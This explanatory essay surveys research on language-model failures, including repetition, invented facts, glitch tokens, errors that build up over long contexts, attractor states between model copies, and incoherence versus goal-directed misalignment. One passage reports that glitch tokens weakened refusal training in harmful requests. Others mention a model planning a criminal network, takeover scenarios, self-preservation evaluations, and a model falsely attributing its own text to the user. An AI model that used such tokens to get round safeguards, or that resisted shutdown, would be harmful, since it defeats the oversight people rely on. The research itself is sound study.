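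The base models were Pythia, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and versions of OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 with up to 70 billion. Pythia gives the cleanest comparison of model sizes because its developers trained every size on the same text in the same way. Most tests used greedy decoding. The first time an answer appeared in a list, it counted as correct or invented, and after that it counted as a repeat.

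One model's list of 25 planets began with the eight real ones. It continued with Pluto and four bodies from the asteroid belt, then repeated those four until the list ended. The study counted Pluto as an invention because it was a wrong answer, even though it exists, so "invention" here includes near misses as well as things the model made up.

### From repetition to invention

The smaller Pythia models recalled few facts and repeated them. Larger ones repeated themselves less and gave more correct answers, but also more false ones. OLMo and Llama 2 showed the same pattern. In the lists about invented subjects, the share of made-up answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with fewer than one billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. No answer about an invented subject could be correct, so the remaining entries, even from the larger models, were repeats or were not answers at all.

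Longer training had a similar effect. Early in training, after 2 to 4 billion tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mostly repeated facts. Later versions from the same training run repeated less and gave more correct answers and more invented ones.

Ivgi and colleagues place patterned text between exact repetition and invention. Such text varies a template without adding much, like a list of web addresses that differ by one letter or the same film credits in slightly different words. Patterned text takes too many forms to count reliably, so they measured variety instead, dividing the number of different tokens in a biography by its length. Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens usually scored 0.7 to 0.8. Scores for weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, while those for stronger models declined more slowly.

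The pattern did not depend on unusual requests, such as one for 25 colours in the Olympic rings. When the prompt gave no number, repeats fell from 16.4 per list in smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in larger ones, while invented items rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

The training objective, predicting human text, may explain why better models invent more. People who write "The following manga were drawn by" usually know some titles, so in human text a list of titles follows. A list of invented but plausible titles looks much more like that text than one title repeated 25 times. If this is right, a model should shift from repeating titles to inventing them as it gets better at predicting human text.

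Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) give a compatible explanation in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. They argue that language models extrapolate from their training data, and make things up when the relevant data are missing or the prompt doesn't lead the model to use them. They also argue that this limits models' reasoning and should ease fears that agency will emerge uncontrollably. But a model doesn't need advanced reasoning to give a false answer that misleads people.

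### Getting a model to stop

Most instruction-tuned models repeated less and invented more than their base versions. Llama 3 70B was the exception. Its instruction-tuned version gave fewer answers of every kind because it more often stopped early or changed the subject. Among the answers it gave, the share that were invented stayed about the same.

To get the other models to stop too, Ivgi and colleagues showed base models three examples of lists that ended once the correct answers ran out. Pythia and OLMo still produced more than seven invented answers per list on average. The Llama base models changed the subject much more often, in some cases leaving 20 of the 25 entries unfilled on average. The researchers also told instruction-tuned models to include only "facts you are sure of", but nearly all of them then invented more answers than before.

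These models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model, so the results can't show how often a 2026 model would invent manga for Haru Tanemura. In its *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI claims "significant advances in reducing hallucinations", the usual term for such inventions. The results for Llama 3 70B also suggest that further training can make a model stop more often. But the Gemma 4 models that Lazaridis and colleagues tested in 2026 still often looped on long factual lists.

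### The order within one answer

Within a single long answer, the order was reversed. A list usually began with correct answers, then gave invented ones and ended in repeats. Llama 3 8B followed a similar pattern in a biography of a Spanish actress. It started with accurate statements about her films, then gave false names for her parents and brothers, restated the film credits in new words and finally repeated whole sentences.

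Ivgi and colleagues tested whether this order could be due to chance by comparing the real sequences with random shuffles of the same answers. The real sequences followed the order significantly more closely in all 42 combinations of model and test. Part of this result follows from the scoring, since an answer can count as a repeat only after it has appeared once. But the scoring doesn't explain why correct answers came before invented ones.

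Raising the sampling temperature made Pythia-12B repeat less but invent more, and it gave fewer correct answers. The researchers suggest that sampling misses some facts that are only slightly more probable than the alternatives. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 51%, greedy decoding always picks it, while sampling at temperature 1 misses it 49% of the time. Nucleus sampling also reduced repetition and increased invention.

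Changing a decoding setting removes many loops, which partly supports the view that decoding causes them. But the model still lacks the knowledge, and the failure that replaces the loop is harder to notice.

### When the right answer is improbable text

A model can also give a fluent wrong answer when the prompt contains everything it needs. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on eleven tasks, most of which have a simple mechanical solution, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024). One task was decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The method is the same whether the message is "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" or "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

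Even so, the models were much better at producing probable sentences. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Task | Accuracy, probable answer | Accuracy, improbable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Decode a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
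| GPT-4 | Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| o1-preview | Decode a shift cipher | 92% | 47% |

When one word in a coded message was replaced by an unlikely one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. For example, in one message some names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed".

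McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) is proportional to P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor measures how well an answer fits the coded letters, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. For a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every answer except the right one, so the second should make no difference. But a network's estimates are imprecise. Suppose it estimates that "chanted" fits the letters 20 times better than "changed", while "changed" is 100 times more common in such a sentence. The model then gives "changed" five times the probability of "chanted".

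If the model can hardly read the cipher, its answer depends almost entirely on which text is probable regardless of the input. GPT-4 decoded the text correctly at least half the time for shifts of 1, 3 and 13 places, the most common ones online, and less than 3% of the time for every other shift. In one case with a shift of 10, the correct answer was a sentence about a university professor, but GPT-4 wrote "To be or not to be", a famous quotation that is probable whatever the input.

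Common phrases do not explain every such error. An earlier version of the paper, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), describes GPT-4 writing "decryption" where the message had "decision". "Decryption" is the rarer word, but the instructions had mentioned a cipher, which seems to have influenced the answer.

Reasoning training reduced some of these weaknesses. Earlier models did much worse on rare versions of a task, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 99.9% on that version and 100% on the common one. On harder tasks it still did worse on the rare version, for example when sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. It also tended to write longer chains of thought when the right answer was improbable. Much stronger reasoning models have followed since o1-preview's release in September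 2024, so these figures may well be out of date.

Errors of this kind move towards common text. This is different from moving towards a goal, but it can still cause harm. Suppose a model transcribes a blurred prescription for a tablet that the patient should take once a week. The model may write "once a day" because that instruction is more common, and the sentence would look correct.

### Tokens the model has hardly seen

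Some strange inputs look normal to a person. Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, separately from the model and on a smaller dataset. A string may be common enough in that dataset to become a single token but almost never appear in the model's training text. The model therefore has little chance to learn the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) links these under-trained tokens, also known as glitch tokens, to invented and garbled output.

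The most famous glitch token is "SolidGoldMagikarp". According to *GlitchProber* (2024), LessWrong forum users first explored such tokens, which caused unexpected output in models like GPT-2 and GPT-J. *GlitchMiner* (2024) describes the typical results as repetitive, nonsensical or completely unrelated text, which is close to what the weak-failure view predicts. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that Llama 2 models of different sizes had only about a third of their glitch tokens in common, so the tokenizer alone does not determine which tokens cause trouble.

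Newer models have the same problem. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. Each model had to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. The share of tokens that failed at least one test ranged from 11.9% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% in the older Mistral-7B. This is a broad definition of failure, and 15% to 29% of the failing tokens failed only the counting test. Larger models did somewhat better. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 failed on 17.2% of tokens, and the 70-billion-parameter version failed on 12.4%.

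A model's response to a strange input can be fluent but wrong. In one example, a model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts. A user who had never heard of the library would have no reason to doubt the second answer.

Tang and colleagues also tested the explanation by replacing each glitch token with smaller, well-trained tokens that spell the same string, leaving the network unchanged. This fixed 85% of the failing tokens on average. Because the string stayed the same, most of the failures must come from how the model represents the token.

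Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of them. After the repair, the figure was 6.1%. An unfamiliar token can apparently weaken the effect of a model's refusal training while leaving it able to give a harmful answer. This fits the weak-failure view less well, because the models did not collapse into noise, although the harmful aim came from the user rather than from a goal of the model's own. The experiment used models with safety training, so it doesn't show how a pure imitator would behave.

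Evidence about the largest commercial models is thinner. Tang and colleagues cite reports about GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the GPT-6 report is a user's bug report of an endless loop. Under-trained tokens could pass from one model to the next when developers reuse a tokenizer. According to the model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, its tokenizer extends the one for GPT-4o and o4-mini. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses the open model's parameters to infer what OpenAI trained its models on, including GPT-5. One reader warned that the size of an embedding is not conclusive evidence because many factors affect it.

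### Repeated words and random strings

A long run of one word gives a base model a clear pattern to copy, and so does a repeated string of random tokens, as Xu and colleagues found with their small Wikipedia model. Copying circuits are the best current explanation for the behaviour in both cases. Other researchers have found that very unusual prompts, including repetitive ones, can make a model reproduce text it memorised in training. Ivgi and colleagues looked for memorised passages in their results and found only common phrases a few tokens long, so missing knowledge alone doesn't seem to make a model reproduce memorised text.

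The evidence on how chatbots from 2025 and 2026 respond to repeated words is mostly anecdotal. The blog Coagulopath discusses what happens when someone types "hi" to a model hundreds of times. It argues that a real user would do this only as a test, so a playful reply is a response to what the prompt implies rather than arbitrary. If so, even a nearly empty prompt gives a trained model some guidance, because it contains information about who wrote it.

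Meaningless strings can also replace the words in a task. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues describe a planning test in which GPT-4 had to rearrange coloured blocks. It found a working plan for 35.6% of the problems. The experimenters then replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words or codes, without changing the underlying problems. GPT-4's success rate fell to zero, or 2% with one worked example.

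This supports the prediction that a model will get worse at planning as its context becomes stranger. If GPT-4 could not plan with unfamiliar names for blocks, it was unlikely to carry out a competent plan in a wholly unfamiliar setting. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the gains McCoy and colleagues measured in o1-preview on rare tasks show that this sort of weakness can shrink quickly.

### A message that seems unfinished

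In July 2026, users noticed that Claude Opus 5 could respond strangely to a message that introduced more text but ended before including it. In the forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, the prompt was "see the below" followed by a dash. The replies looked so much like other people's messages that the writer at first suspected a leak. He later concluded that Claude was "acting like a base model" and filling in the rest of his own message. When he asked for a "math proof below", it produced a proof. When he asked why it had written the text, Claude consistently claimed that it had come from him.

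*I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026), a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, describes 649 trials with bare punctuation. One reply was about a cartographer and ran to roughly 5,000 tokens. The effect did not appear every time. In *What Claude saw below*, Claude answered the first attempt only by saying that nothing had arrived.

The users' explanation is that the model failed to recognise that the user's turn was over, so it continued the turn as a base model would. This is plausible, but it comes from informal trials, and no direct evidence from inside the network confirms it. If it is correct, Opus 5 fell back on fluently imitating a likely author rather than looping. *Conditioning Predictive Models* would lead one to expect roughly this, although nothing in these replies suggests a harmful aim.

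### How weak a failure invention is

Invention, like looping, seems to serve no goal. In the lists that Ivgi and colleagues collected, a made-up manga title fills a gap, and the model gains nothing if someone believes it.

Inventions are much harder to notice than repeats, though. A simple program can find repeats by comparing list entries. To find inventions, Ivgi and colleagues needed complete lists of correct answers, and for the biographies they used another language model to check each statement against Wikipedia. Users often ask questions because they don't know the answers, so they would struggle to do the same.

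When a model becomes more accurate, its remaining made-up statements can be harder to catch. Suppose a reader checks three random statements in a biography that contains twenty. If ten are false, the reader has a 10.5% chance of missing all of them. If two are false, that chance rises to 71.6%, so the reader is much more likely to trust the errors that remain.

The harm a false answer does depends on who uses it. Someone who follows a false dose could be injured, while a false manga title does little harm. Errors can also enter software. In tests by Tang and colleagues, five models completed code identifiers containing glitch tokens correctly only 52.6% of the time, and a wrong identifier can break a program or make it use the wrong data.

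A model that invents facts does not resist being stopped, and ending the run still works. But the simple remedies are unreliable. Asking for only those facts that were certain made most instruction-tuned models invent more, and so did raising the temperature, a standard remedy for loops.

On the rival view, imitators can fail competently, so better models should loop less and more of their remaining failures should be purposeful. The tests by Ivgi and colleagues support the first prediction but not the second, since the failures that replaced the loops were mostly aimless. The weak-failure view is right about that aimlessness, but wrong that aimless failures will also be easy to see.

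## What happens as a model reads more of its own text

When a model invents a manga title, the title stays in the context and can affect everything the model writes next. As its own text builds up, the model may loop or produce noise, but it may also make mistakes more and more often or settle on a subject that nobody asked for.

### How errors add up

The simplest account treats each step as an independent chance to fail. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the probability that it completes t steps without an error is pᵗ. With a 1% error rate per step, about 37% of 100-step runs have no errors, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

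Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that small improvements therefore matter a great deal. The number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, this gives 69 steps at 1% error and 693 steps at 0.1%.

The formula assumes that the error rate never changes and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and real models violate both, with opposite effects.

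Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of steps but has a 50% chance of repairing it at each later step. About 98% of runs will then be on track at step 100, although only 37% will have had no errors. Now suppose the model never repairs an error, and its first error raises its error rate to 10% for the rest of the run. The share of error-free runs is still 37%, since the error rate doesn't change until the first error. But the average number of errors per run rises from 1 to about 4.3.

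Models may be worse at repair than assumed in the first example. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. The survey also leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks.

### Errors planted in the history

To find out whether mistakes lead to more mistakes, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

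The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

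The growing length of the context or the mistakes in it could have caused this decline. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the history of earlier turns with an artificial one that had the same format and a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

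Larger models stayed much more accurate over many turns. Three with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns contained no errors. But they still showed self-conditioning, becoming less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

This differs from the self-reinforcement of a repeated phrase, because each wrong total is usually a new number that the model can't copy from earlier text. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model drifts towards "a personality that makes errors". A transcript full of wrong sums probably comes from someone who is bad at sums, so a good prediction of what follows will include more wrong sums. The view that imitators can fail competently relies on the same kind of inference from a context to its author. Here the inferred author is only careless and the failure is weak, but a context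 could also suggest an author with a more harmful trait.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task rather than produce a likely continuation. Or the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their earlier chains of thought were no longer in the context and their new ones did not refer back to previous answers.

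The second explanation has some direct support, because removing earlier turns from the context also helped non-thinking models. Asking those models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. It is therefore uncertain how much reinforcement learning contributes. Adding numbers is also far simpler than most real work, although the researchers report self-conditioning in agents on more realistic tests, such as the simulated online shop WebShop.

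### Decline over many turns of conversation

In a conversation, some of the text comes from another person, which might help a model recover. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compared 15 models on the same tasks, with the instructions given either all at once or piece by piece by a simulated user. In one piece-by-piece task, the user first asked only how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs, then added in later messages how fast he makes them and how fast they melt.

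Average performance across six kinds of task, including computer code and database queries, fell from 90% with full instructions to 65% in conversation. The drop appeared in every model, even in conversations of two turns, so a long context can't be the main cause. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse in conversation. The larger change was a much wider gap between the best and worst attempts at the same task.

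Models often proposed a complete solution before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on that first attempt. Laban and Hayashi conclude that a model that takes a wrong turn does not recover. Their test was lenient in that a model could make several attempts, and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct. The piecemeal version both delayed the facts and filled the context with the model's own attempts, and only the second effect concerns how a model responds to its own text. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

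Decline can level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) followed models through rewriting tasks and simulated conversations from the τ-bench benchmark, and found that their drift stopped growing. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the level at which it settled. In the earlier example with repairs, the share of runs off track also stops growing, at about 2%, when new errors and repairs balance.

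### Two copies of a model in conversation

When two copies of a model talk to each other, nearly all the text in the context is the model's own. Anthropic described the best-known result in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Experimenters connected two copies and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages.

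These are some of the counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns:

| Word or emoji | Conversations that contain it | Average uses per conversation | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "consciousness" | 100% | 95.7 | 553 |
| "eternal" | 99.5% | 53.8 | 342 |
| "love" | 95% | 52.8 | 411 |
| Star emoji with a trail | 65.5% | 29.5 | 511 |
| Spiral emoji | 16.5% | 15.0 | 2,725 |

The words recur in nearly every conversation, but about nine-tenths of the spirals come from a single conversation. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an experimenter recalls that the conversations ended in somewhat different places, but basically all moved through consciousness and gratitude to something like spiritual bliss. They followed a far more regular course than noise would, even though the last messages may look like degeneration.

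Anthropic says it did not intentionally train the model to do this. In automated safety tests that gave Claude a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, the theme also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one, Claude began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and ended by writing short lines about a "gateless gate". The drift ended a harmful plan in that case, but it could also derail useful work.

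Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with seven other models. Each held five conversations of 60 messages with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual theme in the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The theme is therefore neither unique to Anthropic's models nor common to all of them. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that reached the theme, also judged which conversations had done so.

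The researchers then gave models harmful requests with the finished conversation still in the context. The share of safe responses rose in every model that had room to improve. It rose more after conversations with a spiritual ending, but the conversations with and without such endings came largely from different models, so the theme may not be the reason. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash harder to misuse.

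Other models return to other subjects. In the informal experiments in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of GPT-5.2 kept designing procedures and systems. When prompted to discuss climbing, they moved on to writing polished scripts for settling arguments about how climbing gyms grade their routes, and ended up sending each other "Grades are local" over and over. A recurring theme can lead into an ordinary repetition loop.

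In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a process reaches from many starting points and tends to return to after a small disturbance. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in debates of up to 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They converted each message to a list of numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for its topic. When models debated copies of themselves, each model's final messages formed a separate group, closer to one another than to those of any other model. The groups persisted when they gave both copies a neutral role and when they repeated selected debates.

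Different models in the same debate moved each other away from these usual endpoints, but to different degrees. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners and changed little itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

### How a theme can arise

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares conversations between chatbots to a game in which an AI image generator copies its own picture again and again until the result is a caricature. Each copy exaggerates a slight bias in the one before. Two friendly chatbots could exaggerate each other's warmth or philosophical interest in the same way. If every message were 5% more effusive than the last, the sixtieth reply would be nearly 19 times as effusive as the opening message.

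This explains why a small tendency grows, but not where it comes from. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* considers the idea that long conversations push chatbots off-distribution until they revert to the behaviour of a base model. Its tests of Olmo 3 at different stages of training give this only mixed support. Late in supervised fine-tuning, all five test conversations ended up repeating the same paragraphs back and forth word for word. Preference tuning made the conversations much more varied. Early in reinforcement learning they covered physics and deep-sea animals, but by step 2,300 four out of five turned into calm, meditative fragments.

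The meditative style became stronger as reinforcement learning went on, which we would not expect if it were just what remains when later training wears off. Five conversations per stage are too few to settle this, and the finished Olmo models had no single theme. Still, the results are a reason not to treat Claude's spiritual theme as evidence of what a pure imitator of human text would do.

*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of later Anthropic tests, also suggests that training matters. The most common main topic was consciousness for Claude Opus 4, in about 35% of conversations, and "performativity" for Opus 4.6, in about 46%. The 35% is lower than Anthropic's original figure at least partly because it counts only conversations where consciousness was the main topic.

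### Whether a stable theme is a goal

A process can return to the same place without any plan to get there. If someone keeps pressing the cosine key on a calculator set to radians, the display settles at 0.739. If they then type in any other number and keep pressing, it settles there again.

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that paraphrased a passage, then repeatedly paraphrased their own output. The wording settled into a stable cycle that served no obvious goal. Ko and Geiping describe it as alternating between two versions.

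A test for a goal therefore has to disturb the conversation and also block the usual way back to the theme. Suppose two copies of Claude have reached the spiritual theme. An experimenter inserts ten messages about a tax return, then replaces the first copy's later messages so that it answers every remark about consciousness with another question about tax. If the theme is only a habit, the second copy should keep answering the questions, perhaps with an occasional spiritual phrase. If it is a goal, the second copy should try another way back to the theme, such as arguing that the tax question depends on the nature of the self, and change its approach when that fails. The experimenter would also need to start fresh conversations with the same tax messages, to see how often the theme appears anyway.

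Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran the simpler half of this test, without the obstacle. He fed GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps, inserted text after the run had settled, and sorted the endings into groups of similar text. Even with no insertion, two runs from the same prompt ended in different groups about 35% of the time, so runs without insertions were an essential baseline. With insertions of up to 400 tokens, the rate levelled off at about 67%.

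Whether inserted text had a lasting effect depended heavily on how much context the software kept. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, a 400-token insertion permanently moved about 36% of runs out of their original group. When it kept everything, the share passed 50% at about 400 tokens and reached 75% to 80% by 1,500. The effect was more likely to last when the model could still read the insertion. A process that just follows its context would behave this way, so the result doesn't require a model that actively returns to its earlier course. But this is a single-author preprint, mostly about one chatbot, and similarity between texts is only a rough guide to what a model might be aiming at.

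The rest of the evidence also fits a habit better than a goal. When Anthropic let the copies of Claude Opus 4 end their conversations, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage. Copies trying to reach that stage would have had a reason to continue. When Anthropic showed Claude the transcripts, it called them joyous and said that such interactions ought to continue. But a model can approve of a state without steering towards it, and Claude might well have praised many other pleasant conversations.

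The strongest evidence for persistence comes from GPT-5.2. In one of the informal experiments, its instructions ruled out designing frameworks, protocols or decision trees, but by turn 22 it was offering a branching procedure for choosing a ten-minute task. This could be a strong stylistic habit that the instructions failed to suppress. When the prompt also set climbing as the topic, three runs stayed on climbing, although the copies analysed every foot slip as a chain of causes. If the model had a goal of designing systems, it probably would not have dropped that goal so easily when the topic changed.

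### Pretrained models that hold to an interpretation

The evidence for models with only pretraining is anecdotal. Some people who used the base version of GPT-4 found it harder to steer than earlier base models, which a user could gradually lead almost anywhere by generating several continuations and keeping the most suitable. GPT-4's base version reacted strongly to small details of the prompt, formed an interpretation and often kept to it even when the user added text that pointed elsewhere. They thought this interpretation was often right, and that a determined user could still redirect the model. They also noticed that it tended to become repetitive after reading text by a chatbot or an unimaginative writer.

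These are impressions, without counts or controlled comparisons. If they are accurate, stubbornness may come from better prediction rather than from a goal. Suppose a model assigns odds of 1,000 to 1 that a passage is satire rather than a news report. A user then adds a sentence that is 20 times more likely in a news report than in satire. The odds are still 50 to 1 in favour of satire, so about 98% of continuations will be satirical.

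An experimenter could check this by adding more sentences of the same kind. By the third, the odds should be 8 to 1 in favour of a news report, and a model that was only predicting should switch from satire to news. If the model kept writing satire, there would have to be another explanation, more likely a habit of copying than a plan.

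## Whether failures are random or consistent

A single transcript often can't show whether a failure was aimless or purposeful, but repeating the task many times may help. The bad results should usually be of the same kind if the model is skilfully pursuing a wrong goal, but may differ on every attempt if its behaviour has become incoherent.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured what share of AI models' error comes from variation between attempts. They found that this share grows as models reason for longer, and they expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. That conclusion depends on whether inconsistent results mean that a model has no goal.

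### The hot mess idea

The name comes from a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher who later co-wrote the paper. Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". People, for example, are intelligent, yet they change their minds and undermine their own plans. By contrast, in a familiar story about AI risk, a superintelligent system takes over the world to make more paperclips. Such a system would have to be extremely coherent, with nearly everything it did serving that one goal.

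Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of animals and other organisms, people, organisations and machine learning models. Five scientists ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single consistent set of goals. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. But the raters often disagreed about coherence, and he calls the survey a pilot experiment.

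In a forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, several commenters suspected that the raters had judged how simple each entity's behaviour was rather than how coherent it was. One argued that an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispensed water would never pull the lever, even though the tree may seem coherent. Another pointed out that people routinely kill amoebas with bleach, although an amoeba's behaviour is more consistent than a person's.

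Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 80% to 40%, effectiveness still rises from 8 to 40, so a more capable system can be more dangerous even if it is less coherent.

### Dynamical systems and optimisers

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They write that language models "prior to reinforcement learning, are dynamical systems, but not optimizers". A dynamical system is anything that moves from one state to the next by a rule. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the rule adds a token. An optimiser is a dynamical system whose steps reliably improve some quantity, such as a score.

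Only a tiny fraction of all possible rules optimise a fixed quantity. Hägele and colleagues infer that turning a model into an optimiser will take considerable effort, and may be no easier than training it to pursue the right goals.

RobertM (2026) answers in a forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, with a passage he had Claude Opus 4.5 write. Its argument is that rules that produce grammatical English are also vanishingly rare, yet language models produce grammatical English because training doesn't pick rules at random. Sohl-Dickstein accepts this but replies that developers have to work hard to get almost every useful property.

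Rarity alone may not show that goal pursuit is harder to learn than grammar. Pretraining isn't directly aimed at producing an optimiser, which fits the view that failures will be weak. But it trains the model on a great deal of text by people pursuing goals, and the argument from rarity doesn't show how much of that skill the model acquires.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

In statistics, bias is the part of an error that remains after averaging over many attempts, and variance is the part that differs between attempts. Kitchen scales that always read 50 grams too high have bias. Scales whose readings jump around the true weight have variance. When both are measured in squared units,

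error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence ranges from 0, where the model makes exactly the same error every time, to 1, where its errors cancel out on average.

Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each trained model fixed and asked it the same question repeatedly.

Suppose a question has four options, and an experimenter records each answer as a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. A wrong answer differs from the right one in two places, so its squared error is 2. These are the results for three invented models:

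| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the right option | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Chooses the first wrong option | 90% | 30% | 10% |
| Chooses the second wrong option | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Chooses the third wrong option | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Error | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Bias² | 1.62 | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Models A and B are both wrong 90% of the time. When Model A is wrong, it always picks the same option, so its bias² is 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62, and its variance is 0.18. Model B's variance is four times as large because its wrong answers are spread evenly over three options.

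Model C has the highest error-incoherence of the three, even though all its wrong answers are the same. Under the squared measure, any model that is right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer has an error of 2(1 − p) and a variance of 2p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A model that makes one particular harmful choice once in 100 attempts, and is right the other 99 times, scores 0.99.

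### The models and tests

The main language models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, all with reasoning switched on. They date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. All were trained further after pretraining, so their results are not direct evidence about models trained only to imitate text.

| Test | Task | What the researchers compared |
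|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Advanced multiple-choice science questions | The answers, or the probabilities the model gave to each option |
| MMLU | 5,700 general-knowledge multiple-choice questions | The answers |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real software problems for an agent to fix | Which automatic tests the agent's code passed |
| Model-Written Evals | Questions about self-preservation and similar safety topics | The chosen option, or the content of a free answer |

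The experiments usually sampled at least 30 responses per question. For GPQA and MMLU, this meant three responses for each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. The variance on these tests therefore includes sensitivity to the examples as well as randomness in decoding.

For the multiple-choice questions, the main measure uses logarithms instead of squares, but Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with squared error. To score a group of questions, they divide the total variance by the total error. The free-response safety questions had no single correct answer, so the researchers measured only how much the content of the answers varied.

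### Error-incoherence and the length of reasoning

Error-incoherence was generally higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer, and on software tasks where the agent took more actions. The pattern was less clear in the safety tests. For the multiple-choice version, the paper's appendix leaves out question sets that showed no noticeable trend. In one of the most variable cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

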